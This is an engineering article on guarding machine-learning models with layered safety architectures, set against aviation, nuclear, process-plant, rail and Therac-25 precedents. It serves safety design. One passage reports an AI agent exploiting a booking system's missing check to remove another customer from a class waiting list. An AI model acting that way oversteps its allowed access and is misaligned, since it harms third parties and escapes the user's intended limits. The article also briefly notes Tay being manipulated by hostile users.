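# Layered architectures for high-assurance AI systems

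## Why put layers around an AI model, and what each layer does

A layered architecture for a high-assurance AI system surrounds a machine-learning model with simpler components that limit the harm its mistakes can do. Engineers use it where a failure could kill people or do comparable damage, and where nobody can fully verify how the model will behave. The surrounding components screen the model's inputs, restrict its outputs, check its proposed actions against explicit rules, and take control when a check fails. The approach is older than the current wave of AI. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) compare it to the methods engineers developed years ago for using off-the-shelf software, or software of uncertain origin, in critical systems.

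One example is a driverless shuttle that carries passengers along a fixed street route among pedestrians and other traffic. It travels at 8 metres per second, about 29 km/h. Its brakes take effect 0.3 seconds after the command and then slow it at 4 m/s². Many times a second, a model uses data from cameras and other sensors to propose a speed and a steering angle. Most of the proposals will be good, but it is hard to show that the bad ones will almost never hurt anyone.

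### Faults, errors, failures and hazards

Safety engineers use the words *failure*, *error* and *fault* in narrow senses. The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

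Bloomfield and Rushby recount a fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 that involved a fault, an error and a failure. The fault was an Uber self-driving car's poor method of combining data from its cameras, radars and lidar (a laser range sensor). As the car approached a woman walking a bicycle across the road, its software labelled her a vehicle, then "other", then a bicycle, then unknown, and so never predicted where she was heading. The error was this incorrect picture of the road. The failure came when the car hit her, 5.6 seconds after its radar first detected her.

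A *hazard* is a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm, such as the shuttle approaching a person with too little road left to stop. A *safety function* is whatever has to happen to prevent a particular hazardous event or reduce its consequences. IEC (2022), the international standards body for electrical equipment, gives an example specification in its overview of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. To stop a pressure vessel from rupturing, a certain valve should open within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, and this function should cut the risk by a factor of 150. The specification states both what must happen and how dependably, and a design can get either one wrong.

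Layers around an AI model are a form of *fault tolerance*, which means avoiding failures even when faults are present. They can keep an error in the model from causing a failure. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a 2026 paper on automated landing, also classifies runtime monitors as fault tolerance, because they watch a model's inputs, behaviour and outputs and can trigger a remedy before harm occurs.

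### How rare a failure has to be

*Assurance* means justifying a claim that a system will cause a specified harm only very rarely. It requires an upper limit on the failure rate and reasons to believe that limit, so better average performance is not enough.

Airliner safety is the usual benchmark for high-assurance systems. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, grades failure conditions by severity and matches each grade with a probability.

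| Severity | Effect on people other than the flight crew | Average probability per flight hour, at most about |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The last figure, one in a billion, comes from British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these, which set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up every hazard looked impractical, so they assumed no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹. The billion-hour target therefore applies to each failure condition, and the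 limit for the whole aircraft is looser. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable it looks, and does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen. A design in which one wrong output from a model could kill everyone aboard breaks the single-failure rule, whatever the calculated probability of that output.

On Bloomfield and Rushby's rough scale, weak assurance supports a failure rate of about 10⁻³, modest 10⁻⁶, strong 10⁻⁹ and exceptional 10⁻¹². They call these allocations speculative, since the right level depends on how many systems are in use and how much harm each can do. For road vehicles, they start from the American rate of a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. A vehicle ten times safer would have about one per billion miles, or roughly 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at 30 mph. They doubt the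 public would accept even this, and quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of the country's present toll, would be a disaster. If the target is a hundred or a thousand times better than human drivers, the shuttle needs the same level of assurance as an airliner.

### Why testing alone falls short

The obvious way to establish a failure rate is to run the system and count. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how little this can prove. Suppose a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, that it fails at some constant but unknown rate, and that the observer knows nothing else about it. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is then

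t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for a thousand more. An even chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore require observing a billion first, which Bloomfield and Rushby put at around 115,000 years of continuous operation. Even odds are also too low for a system that carries passengers, and by the same formula a nine-in-ten chance would require nine billion hours.

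Running many copies at once does not make the method practical, because a thousand copies would still need more than a century. If a thousand shuttles ran day and night for a year without failure, they would log 8.76 million hours, but under the formula their chance of running another billion hours without failure would be less than 1 percent. These figures assume ideal tests, in which the inputs match real service and every result is correctly judged a pass or a failure.

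Yet regulators do certify airliners, and the record justifies them. Unlike an observer who knows only the test results, engineers examine how conventional flight software works, argue from its design that it contains few or no faults, and use tests to confirm a belief they already have good reason to hold. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if an observer is 95 percent confident that a system has no faults, n hours without failure support an expectation of about 10n more. If a new aircraft type will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing can cover that year, and each year without failure then supports the next. The method depends entirely on the prior confidence, and Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical that anyone could justify enough of it for complex software. In one of their examples, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will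 test for only a thousand, must already believe in the million-hour figure before the test begins.

A learned model offers very little of that prior confidence. Its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights set during training, and no engineer can tell from them why it will treat the next image correctly. National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adds that the model cannot be relied on outside the range of its training data, and that the edge of that range is hard to define. The same report compares a 5 percent error rate on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, with the 10⁻⁹ expected of critical subsystems. The comparison is imperfect because it mixes errors per image with failures of a whole subsystem, and a vehicle sees each object in many images. Still, greater accuracy alone would not close the gap. At ten images a second,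 a model that made only one error in 10,000 images would make three to four errors an hour.

### Making the model trustworthy, or guarding it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two broad approaches. Under the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to build confidence in the model itself through careful training data, fine-tuning, analysis and testing. Under the dependability perspective, which Bloomfield and Rushby prefer, developers trust the model as little as possible and rely on simpler components to guard it.

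The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for "AI trustworthiness" and, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, is moving on to requirements for particular domains. Its guidance centres on *learning assurance*, a disciplined process for the data and training behind a model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, a 2026 study of that guidance in practice, reports that it also calls for monitoring the model's input, output and internal representation of the situation during operation. The study finds substantial progress on the first two and a critical gap in the third. In a paper on its approach to AI, EASA warns that engineers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully through requirements, and that a change of context, data or model version can disrupt that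 behaviour.

The main argument for relying on the model is its perception. A good model can recognise a child about to run into the road, which no simple guard can do. It may also detect danger earlier and respond less abruptly. But supporters cannot yet offer a bound on its failures. Techniques for guaranteeing that a network's output stays stable under small changes in its input have so far worked only on relatively simple systems, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, and a stable output can still be wrong.

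Those who favour guards make a stronger claim about the whole system and a much weaker one about the model. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) argues that learned components inevitably have "long-tail" faults, meaning rare mistakes in unusual situations, which make them unfit for safety-critical tasks unless a verifiable monitor accompanies them. The claim is strongest in cases like a drone that is safe anywhere inside a given block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the drone strays and a conventional guidance system can steer it back, so the safety argument holds even if the AI flying it is mediocre.

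Building a guard is much harder for a street than for a block of airspace, because the guard needs the locations of pedestrians, and the best available estimate usually comes from another learned component. A guard that avoids learning, such as a basic emergency-braking system, reacts late and crudely and covers only some hazards. One American study sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories, not all of which are addressed by braking for an obstacle ahead. Bansal and colleagues, who favour guards, name the monitors' limited performance as the major bottleneck.

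Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that most systems need some of both, and that designs differ in how much credit the safety argument gives the model. That seems right, but any credit needs evidence, which is hard to get for the reasons above. Sometimes it is better to change the job. Their example is a shuttle bus on an isolated track, which would not need sophisticated AI perception, though this option is not available for the shuttle on the shared street.

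### The four functions

The guarded arrangement has four functions, each in its own layer. A *boundary* is the interface where data, commands or privileges pass from one layer to the next.

The *intake layer* checks whether incoming data are valid, fresh, authentic, and within the *operational design domain*, the stated conditions in which the system is approved to operate. It can block a frozen camera image, or stop a night-time scene from reaching a model approved only for daylight. It cannot reliably catch every unfamiliar input. The National Academies report that existing methods have difficulty determining whether a new input lies within a model's training data. Designers can use tests to set a threshold for "too unfamiliar", but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a 2026 research agenda, cautions that such a threshold provides only empirical evidence,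 not a guarantee.

*Bounded inference* means running the model under fixed limits on its outputs, response time, resources and authority. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, a 2026 design for business systems built on language models, confines the model to a workflow with a known set of states and caps its calls to tools and other models. The model therefore cannot rewrite the workflow or exhaust the budget. Such limits reduce the damage a wrong answer can do, but they do not stop a wrong answer that falls within them.

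The *rule checker* tests each proposed action against explicit rules and blocks or corrects those that fail. Because the rules are short and written by people, engineers can verify the checker with conventional methods. But the checker relies on the *local model of the world*, the system's current picture of its surroundings. If that picture is wrong, the checker's results can't be trusted, even when the rules are sound.

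The *fallback* is the simpler behaviour, controller or human procedure that takes over when the model is no longer allowed to act. *GURU* (2026), a design for automating engineering work with AI agents, describes the classic example, the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches to a verified fallback as the system nears its safe operating limits. A fallback needs a trigger, and it works only from a *recoverable state*, one from which it can still keep the system safe. Even a successful stop may cause trouble. For example, San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews.

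### One command through the layers

The shuttle is travelling at 8 m/s when a new set of sensor readings arrives. The intake layer checks their age, confirms that they come from the shuttle's own sensors, compares the rain and light with the approved conditions, and passes the readings to the model. The model updates the local picture, which now shows a parked van on the right and a clear lane beyond it, and proposes to hold 8 m/s while moving slightly left.

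The proposal meets the limits of bounded inference because it arrived before its deadline and contains one speed and one steering angle, both within fixed ranges. The model has no direct connection to the motor or the brakes, so the proposal is still only a message. The rule checker then applies its stopping rule, which requires that the shuttle can always stop before the nearest obstacle in its path, given its speed, its 0.3-second delay and its braking of 4 m/s². The lane is clear far enough ahead, so the command goes through to the motor and steering.

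Now a pedestrian steps out from behind the van. If the local picture includes her, the same proposal fails the stopping rule. If a lower speed would satisfy the rule, the checker can substitute it. Otherwise, the fallback takes control from the model and brakes the shuttle to a stop.

But suppose the model misses the pedestrian. The readings are fresh and authentic, the proposal is prompt and within range, and the local picture shows an empty lane, so the stopping rule passes and nothing triggers the fallback. Every layer has worked as specified, and the shuttle is heading for a person at 8 m/s. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a partial remedy, in which the guard works from a simpler, more cautious picture built by conventional software. A range sensor could supply one, since it can detect something solid ahead without identifying it as a pedestrian. However, it would also detect a drifting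 cardboard box, and the shuttle would brake hard for that too.

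## Study how aircraft, reactors and process plants separate control from protection

In aircraft, reactors, process plants and trains, engineers separate *control* from *protection*. Control handles normal operation, such as keeping a reactor at its chosen power or a train on its timetable. Protection prevents disasters by responding to a short list of dangerous conditions, and on most days it does nothing. On the shuttle, the model is part of control, while the rule checker and the fallback are part of protection.

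### The Boeing 777

The Boeing 777 is a fly-by-wire airliner, which means the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers instead of pulling cables. The computers apply *control laws*, the formulas that turn the pilot's inputs and sensor readings into movements of the rudder, elevators and other surfaces.

Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, gives an insider's account of the flight control system. Three digital flight computers calculate the control laws. Four simpler units, mostly analogue, read the positions of the pilot's controls and drive the hydraulic actuators. In ordinary flight, these actuator units send the pilot's inputs to the flight computers over three data buses, and the flight computers send back a command for each control surface. The system has three modes.

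| Mode | What calculates the commands | What the pilot gets | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Flight computers | Every feature, including protection against stalling, overspeed and steep banking | Default |
| Secondary | Flight computers, with reduced functions | No such protection | Failures that Normal mode cannot tolerate, such as the loss of all air data |
| Direct | Actuator units, straight from the pilot's controls | Handling close to Secondary | Failure of all three flight computers or loss of the data buses, among other faults, or a switch in the cockpit |

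The aircraft can fly for a long time in Secondary mode, but an airline is not allowed to dispatch it in that mode. A few surfaces also have mechanical controls that bypass the computers.

The 777's simpler laws come from the Boeing 747, where they had been in service for more than 25 years, according to Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Sha, one of the developers of the Simplex architecture, presents the 777 as a model of how to use complex software safely. The sophisticated laws fly the aircraft, but they should always keep it in a recoverable state, meaning one where the older laws could still hold it stable.

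Bartley's account fits this picture only loosely. The automatic triggers are losses of equipment or data, and none checks whether a Normal command, calculated properly from good data, would endanger the aircraft. Each of the three flight computers has three processing lanes that check one another, and the system uses the middle of the three computers' values. This catches a broken computer, but all nine lanes calculate the same laws, so they would all produce the same wrong answer if a law were wrong. The remaining protections against a wrong law are the pilot, who can disconnect the flight computers, and whatever assurance there is for the Normal laws themselves. The 777 is therefore a good precedent for what to fall back on, though a weak one for detecting when a model has issued a plausible but dangerous command.

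The pilot can also override the protections. The wheel gets heavier when the pilot rolls the aircraft past its bank limit, but the pilot can push through the resistance. Bartley calls this envelope *protection*, as opposed to envelope *limiting*, which would make the limit absolute. Nobody aboard the shuttle can override its limits, so its designers would have to make them absolute or let a remote operator override them.

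Sha describes another division of work in aviation that is closer to the AI case. A flight guidance system, which calculates where to steer, is so complex that it reaches only Level C on the aviation scale for software assurance. Yet it sends steering commands to an autopilot at Level A, the top of the scale, and the flight control system as a whole must also meet Level A. The safety claim therefore has to rest on the autopilot, which must keep the aircraft safe whatever commands it receives.

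### Nuclear reactors

Reactors separate control and protection more sharply, and add a step between them. If a reactor's power begins to climb, the control system moves the control rods to bring it back down. If the power leaves its normal range anyway, a *limitation* system takes stronger action, for example by blocking further withdrawal of the rods or partly reducing power. If the power still reaches a fixed limit, the protection system *trips* the reactor, dropping the rods into the core to stop the chain reaction.

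The EPR, a large pressurised-water reactor of French and German design, shows how designers divide the safety claim among these steps. Nuclear Engineering International describes three lines of defence. The preventive line consists of control and limitation, and the main line contains the protection system. The risk-reduction line covers the case in which a *common-cause failure*, one fault or circumstance that defeats several layers at once, disables the main line's digital systems. In the British version, EDF puts the protection system in Class 1, the highest safety class, and puts limitation in Class 2 along with a backup system that contains no computers.

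The designers added that non-computerised backup after the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation raised significant concerns about the architecture. They also claimed less reliability for the computer-based systems and made network communication from the protection system one-way. An AI developer facing similar doubts about a model could likewise claim less reliability for it and add a different kind of backup. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, reports that countries use different criteria for such backups and have not agreed on how different a backup must be from the main system.

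Westinghouse's *Plant Protection System* is typical in what it sends across the boundary between protection and control. It monitors temperatures, pressures, levels, flows and nuclear instruments, and issues trip commands when they exceed the plant's limits. It also sends signals to the control system through electrical isolation, so a short circuit on the control side cannot travel back.

Control and protection often share sensors, which makes them less separate than one might expect. Sharing lets the control system work from the same measurements that would trip the reactor, so it can keep a margin from the limits and avoid needless shutdowns. However, a bad sensor can mislead both systems, so designers install several sensors for each quantity and require their readings to agree.

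Control and protection may also need to command the same pump or valve. In the British EPR, a priority unit selects which command takes effect. EDF places this unit at the level of the switchgear and actuators, below all the automation, so a safety command can override a control command whatever the computers above are doing. But both sets of commands pass through the unit, so a fault in it could block a safety command. GRS (2025), a German reactor-safety organisation, made this prioritisation a particular focus of its method for assessing reactor control systems.

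### Process plants

Chemical plants and refineries go further and usually use separate equipment for control and protection. The ordinary control system adjusts valves and heaters to make the product. A *safety instrumented system*, with its own sensors, logic unit and valves, shuts down the process or relieves the pressure when a measurement crosses a limit.

The pressure vessel from the IEC example shows why. Suppose the control system holds the vessel at 2 bar by adjusting an inlet valve, and its pressure sensor sticks at 2 bar. The real pressure can now rise while the controller, still reading 2 bar, leaves the valve open. If the safety function used the same sensor, the relief valve that should open at 2.6 bar would stay shut, so the fault that created the danger would also disable the protection against it. With its own sensor and valve, the safety function still works, and the specified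 150-fold reduction in risk remains believable.

Under IEC 61511, the process-industry companion to IEC 61508, the safety function should be independent enough that the control system cannot compromise it. The control system can display the safety system's readings and alarms, but it should not be able to change the limits or cancel a shutdown. Designers also prefer valves that a spring moves to the safe position when power or air pressure fails, so that a cut cable stops production instead of silently removing the protection. Because the safety claim depends on the safety instrumented system, the plant's owners can retune or replace the ordinary controls without revising most of the safety argument.

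### Trains

Railways are most similar to the shuttle, because a computer already drives the trains on many metro lines. *Automatic train operation* handles acceleration, coasting and stopping at platforms. *Automatic train protection* supervises the automatic system as it would a human driver.

The signalling system detects which sections of track are occupied and gives each train a *movement authority*, a point beyond which it may not go. Equipment on the train then calculates the highest speed from which it could still stop in time. Ignoring the delay before the brakes act, that speed is

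v = √(2ad)

where a is the braking rate and d is the distance left. A train that can brake at 0.8 m/s² may travel at about 25 m/s when it has 400 metres left, and at less than 13 m/s when it has 100. If the driving computer exceeds the limit, the protection equipment applies the emergency brake. It does the same if it loses the information it needs.

The driving computer receives the limits and is designed to keep the train within them, but it cannot extend its own authority or release an emergency brake. The safety claim depends on the signalling and the protection equipment. A poor driving program would make trains late and passengers uncomfortable, but it would not cause collisions with other trains.

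The shuttle's stopping rule has the same form, but the shuttle has no equivalent of the railway's track equipment, which detects that a section is occupied without anyone having to recognise a train in a camera image. That equipment does not detect people on the rails, so driverless metros keep them off largely by fencing the track and putting doors along the platforms.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. For shallow tumours, it fired a beam of electrons that magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper ones, it fired a beam with roughly 100 times the current at a target, producing X-rays that a filter evened out. A turntable held the equipment for both modes. If the machine fired the stronger beam with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing would weaken it.

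An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits to monitor the beam, as well as mechanical interlocks that physically prevented the machine from operating in an unsafe arrangement. Leveson recounts in *Medical Devices* that the manufacturer chose not to duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25 and gave many of its jobs to software. The 1983 safety analysis apparently left out software errors. It assigned "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without justification.

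*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs an accident at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. An operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about 8 seconds to set its magnets. The software checked for edits only while a flag was set, and it cleared that flag after the first of several delays. A fast typist could therefore finish a correction that one part of the program missed, leaving the machine with some settings from the old prescription and some from the new.

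The screen showed that the beam was ready. The patient was prescribed 180 rads but, according to later simulations, received 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second. The beam had overwhelmed the chambers that measured it, so the console showed an underdose. The operator, who was used to harmless stoppages, pressed the key to continue. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after the accident, the same operator made and corrected the same typing error, and a second patient received a fatal overdose.

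The Therac-20 contained the same bug. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that his machine blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began to use it. He traced the trouble to the unusual ways the students edited the settings. The software was making the same error that killed two patients in Tyler, but in the Therac-20 independent hardware circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance.

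The software had also worked correctly tens of thousands of times, and Leveson argues that the manufacturer mistook this reliability for safety. Leveson and Turner caution against blaming a single bug, since complex software will always have another. The eventual redesign added hardware safeguards, but Leveson (2017) reports in *The Therac-25* that software still often replaces standard backups and interlocks, and often controls those that remain.

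### What the precedents have in common

The safety claim usually depends on a small part of the system. Sha illustrates this with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow, simple sorter but cannot verify a fast, complicated one. They can still use the fast one if it can only rearrange the items and a short routine checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow sorter does the work. The system then always sorts correctly, and engineers need to verify only the checker, the slow sorter and the isolation that keeps the fast program from interfering with either.

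Separation of sensors and actuators is more a matter of degree. Process plants separate them almost completely, reactors often share measurements between control and protection, and the 777's Normal and Secondary modes run on the same computers. Each shared part needs justification, because two layers multiply each other's protection only to the extent that they fail independently. For the shuttle, a separate range sensor and a separate brake circuit would add more protection than a second program reading the same camera.

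Protection also needs a margin between normal operation and harm. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) divides a machine's states into three groups. In operational states the machine does its job, mishap states involve damage or injury, and hazardous states lie between them. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap. A protective device should act when the machine leaves the operational states, while some margin remains, as a circuit breaker does when the current grows too large.

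Finally, the protection system can stop the control system, but not the other way round. The control system may send the protection system information, such as a train's speed on a railway, but not commands that would weaken the protection. Boeing deliberately made an exception in the 777, where the pilot can override the protection, because the pilot is trained and can see the whole situation. Letting an AI model raise its own limits would be a much worse exception.

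### Where the analogy with AI weakens

A reactor trip system compares a few physical quantities, such as temperature, with fixed limits. Engineers know how thermometers fail and can install four in case one does. No gauge directly measures whether a pedestrian is ahead, so the shuttle's guard may have to rely on learned perception.

Besides the local model of the world, a guard needs a *domain model*, which describes how the things in the local model behave, including braking distances, tyre friction and human reaction times. Engineers can write and check the domain model, so the local model is the weak point. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system *assuredly guarded* only if its guards use no AI or machine learning for perception or action. This rules out a self-driving car whose guard relies on learned perception, but the drone in its block of airspace can qualify.

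Automatic emergency braking is a car's closest equivalent to a reactor trip. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections. If the braking system were more sensitive, the main driving system would have to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger it, and so would drive worse than it could. Reactor operators make a similar trade-off when they keep the plant away from its trip limits, but those limits are fixed, while a car's depend on what other road users do.

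Protection may also have to work far more often with a model than in a well-run plant, where the control system is good enough that the safety system may go a year without a real demand. If a model made 3.6 errors an hour, as in the earlier example, and every error required the guard to act, a guard that failed once in 10,000 demands would let an error through about every 2,800 hours, or every four months of continuous running. Most errors would be harmless, so the true interval should be longer, but a guard that would be excellent with a conventional controller may still be inadequate with a poor model.

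For many AI systems, it is also unclear what limit the guard should enforce. Fault tolerance depends on recognising errors, and a pressure of 2.6 bar is easy to recognise. In traditional hazard analysis, engineers ask what happens if an output is late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that for AI, engineers may also have to ask what happens if the output is a lie, biased or offensive. A short, verifiable check for any of these is hard to imagine.

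Systems also differ in whether stopping is a safe state. A train can stop safely, and so can the shuttle most of the time, though not on a railway crossing. A reactor still needs cooling long after it trips, because the fuel keeps producing heat. A language-model agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records may do more harm by stopping than by continuing, and a chatbot does not make someone in a medical emergency safe by refusing to answer. These tasks are more like flying the 777 than running a reactor or a train, because an airliner cannot stop in mid-air and needs a fallback that can finish the flight.

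## Decide what each layer must guarantee

Designers of a layered AI system need a short, exact list of duties for every layer, like the one for a reactor's protection system. They can produce these lists in five steps: drawing the system boundary, identifying the hazards, stating a safety function for each hazard, assigning each function to a layer, and writing a contract at every boundary between layers. A *contract* states what a layer assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if that assumption holds.

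### From hazards to layers

The system boundary determines what the analysis covers, so hazards outside it tend to go unnoticed. Bloomfield and Rushby trace many failures of complex systems to boundaries that included the machine and its immediate users but left out the people and organisations around them. They cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA, a hazard analysis method that looks beyond broken parts, to two AI systems. One monitored drug prescriptions and the other recognised faces for the criminal justice system. STPA revealed previously unrecognised hazards in both.

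Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a smaller case in which a man in Australia asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, removed the first person on the list, and could not restore that person's place. An analysis that covered only the man and his agent would have missed this hazard, because the agent harmed another customer.

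Lu and Bengio also point out that the boundary is relative. A model and its guards can form one component of a larger system, which then needs its own analysis. The shuttle, with all its layers, is part of a transport service that includes remote operators, mechanics and the fire crews who share its street.

The shuttle's hazards include getting too close to a person to stop in time, leaving its lane, driving in fog that its sensors cannot penetrate, and stopping on a railway crossing. For less familiar jobs, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how an incompetent or malicious person might behave in a similar setting. They think this question would have exposed the main hazard of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Hostile users taught it to post racist messages in less than a day.

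Before designers assign a hazard to a layer, they should ask whether they can remove the hazard. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) repeats the order of preference in IEC 61508: inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Layers around a model belong to the second step. At 8 m/s, the shuttle needs 10.4 metres to stop, including 2.4 metres before its brakes take effect. Limiting it to 4 m/s would reduce the total to 3.2 metres and make every guarantee about stopping easier to keep.

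Each remaining safety function goes to a layer that has the information and authority to perform it. The intake layer can detect fog. Bounded inference can reject any speed above 8 m/s. The rule checker can keep enough road clear for stopping, and the fallback can brake when no proposed command is acceptable. The fallback cannot handle the railway crossing alone, because braking could stop the shuttle on the tracks. The rule checker must therefore keep the shuttle from entering the crossing until there is room on the far side.

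### The shuttle's contracts

Suppose the shuttle's sensor readings can be up to 0.1 seconds old when they reach the model, and the model has another 0.1 seconds to respond. The main contracts might then look like this.

| Layer | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Intake layer | Sensors and clocks work within their specifications | Readings come from the shuttle's own sensors, are at most 0.1 seconds old, and fall within the approved light and weather |
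| Bounded inference | The intake layer's guarantee holds | Within 0.1 seconds, one speed of at most 8 m/s and one steering angle within a fixed range, or no command |
| Rule checker | The local picture shows every obstacle in the shuttle's path for at least 12 metres, and the brakes work as specified | Every command it passes leaves room to stop before the nearest obstacle |
| Fallback | The shuttle is in a recoverable state, and the brakes work as specified | The shuttle stops within 10.4 metres of the takeover |

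The 12 metres in the rule checker's contract depend on the two contracts above it. The age of the readings, the model's response time and the brakes' delay add up to 0.5 seconds, in which the shuttle covers 4 metres, and braking takes another 8. An engineer who considered only the brakes would write a rule requiring 10.4 metres. That rule would accept an obstacle 11 metres away, but the shuttle would hit it at nearly 3 m/s, even if braking began at once and every component met its own specification.

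Designers also have to trace every assumption to another layer's guarantee or to outside evidence that supports it. Maintenance records and the intake layer's weather check can support the assumption about the brakes. Nothing in the table supports the assumption that the local picture shows every obstacle. Bounded inference covers only the form and timing of the model's output.

### Eight ways to guard a model

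Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements of a model and its guards, which differ mainly in where the guards get their picture of the world. They divide the AI into a perception part, which builds the picture, and an action part, which plans from it. An *action guard*, such as the shuttle's rule checker, tests planned actions against a picture that AI perception builds. A *backup guard* uses only conventional engineering, including its own simple sensing, and can override the rest of the system.

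| | Arrangement | Can engineers assure the whole system? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model with no guard | No |
| 2 | A model with a backup guard | Yes, if the backup covers the hazards acceptably |
| 3 | A model with an action guard that uses the model's picture | No |
| 4 | A model with both guards | Yes, through the backup |
| 5 | As 3, but a different AI perception system gives the guard its own picture | No |
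| 6 | As 3, but different AI perception systems contribute to one shared picture | Weakly |
| 7 | As 6, with a backup guard | Yes, through the backup |
| 8 | As 7, with several backup guards for different conditions and an assured detector that selects one | Yes, through the backups |

The shuttle's contracts describe arrangement 3. Engineers can *verify* its rule checker by proving that it passes only commands that leave room to stop in whatever picture it receives. They cannot *assure* it, because assurance concerns what happens on the street. Their proof shows that the shuttle can stop if the picture is right, but they lack good enough evidence that it is.

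This is why the checker passed the command in the earlier missed-pedestrian example, and further work on the checker would not have changed that. The checker is still useful because it catches bad plans based on accurate perception. Bloomfield and Rushby see the same limit in several published designs, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which is meant to keep a car from creating unsafe situations, and REDriver, which compares a car's planned path with Chinese traffic law.

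A backup guard avoids the problem because it does not use the model's picture. In arrangement 2, the backup guard is enough for a drone confined to a block of airspace, but on a street it may intervene too often and too roughly. Arrangement 4 adds an action guard, which cannot provide assurance but should reduce how often the backup has to act. For example, if a cardboard box drifted into the road, an action guard that treated it as an unknown obstruction could change lanes before the backup braked hard.

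It is less clear that arrangement 6 deserves a better rating than arrangement 5. Bloomfield and Rushby object to 5 because nothing compares the two pictures, so neither gains any assurance from the other. But a shuttle built this way would hit a pedestrian only if she was missing from both pictures or one of the planning steps failed. In arrangement 6, the result also depends on how the software merges the perceptions, and poor merging contributed to the Uber crash in Arizona. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that separate pictures should improve safety, though they are difficult to manage without false alarms. The higher rating for 6 may reflect how well engineers can argue that the system is safe more than how often it would hit someone.

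Arrangement 8 is meant to make backup guards less crude by fitting each one to a narrow set of conditions, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a *micro-ODD*. In dense traffic, forward-looking radar could trigger emergency braking. On a highway, cameras with conventional software could look further ahead and slow the vehicle gently. The detector that chooses between guards also needs assurance, and Bloomfield and Rushby say only that building it without AI is conceivable. A fixed route should help, because the shuttle's position could determine which guard applies.

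The cheapest improvement for the shuttle is to add the range sensor discussed earlier and connect it to the brakes through conventional software. This turns arrangement 3 into arrangement 4. The sensor supports the missing assumption for solid objects straight ahead, but not for a cyclist approaching from the side.

### What the standards allow

TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted word for word as a national standard, lists three architectural options for AI. The first is to switch to a backup that uses no AI, such as another controller or a power cutoff, when a monitor detects trouble. The second is to have a supervisor confine the AI to a safe set of actions, but if the limits are too tight, the AI behaves like the limiter and there is no reason to use it. The third is to run several models and combine their outputs or use voting, preferably with different development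 teams, training data and sensors for each model.

As published, TR 5469 describes the three options without requiring any of them, and designers can use them alone or in combination. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a set of slides on a late draft, reserved redundant models for cases where designers have neither a backup nor known safe limits. That restriction seems better, because if designers use only voting among redundant models, the safety claim still rests entirely on learned components. Part of a follow-on ISO/IEC specification was still in draft in April 2026.

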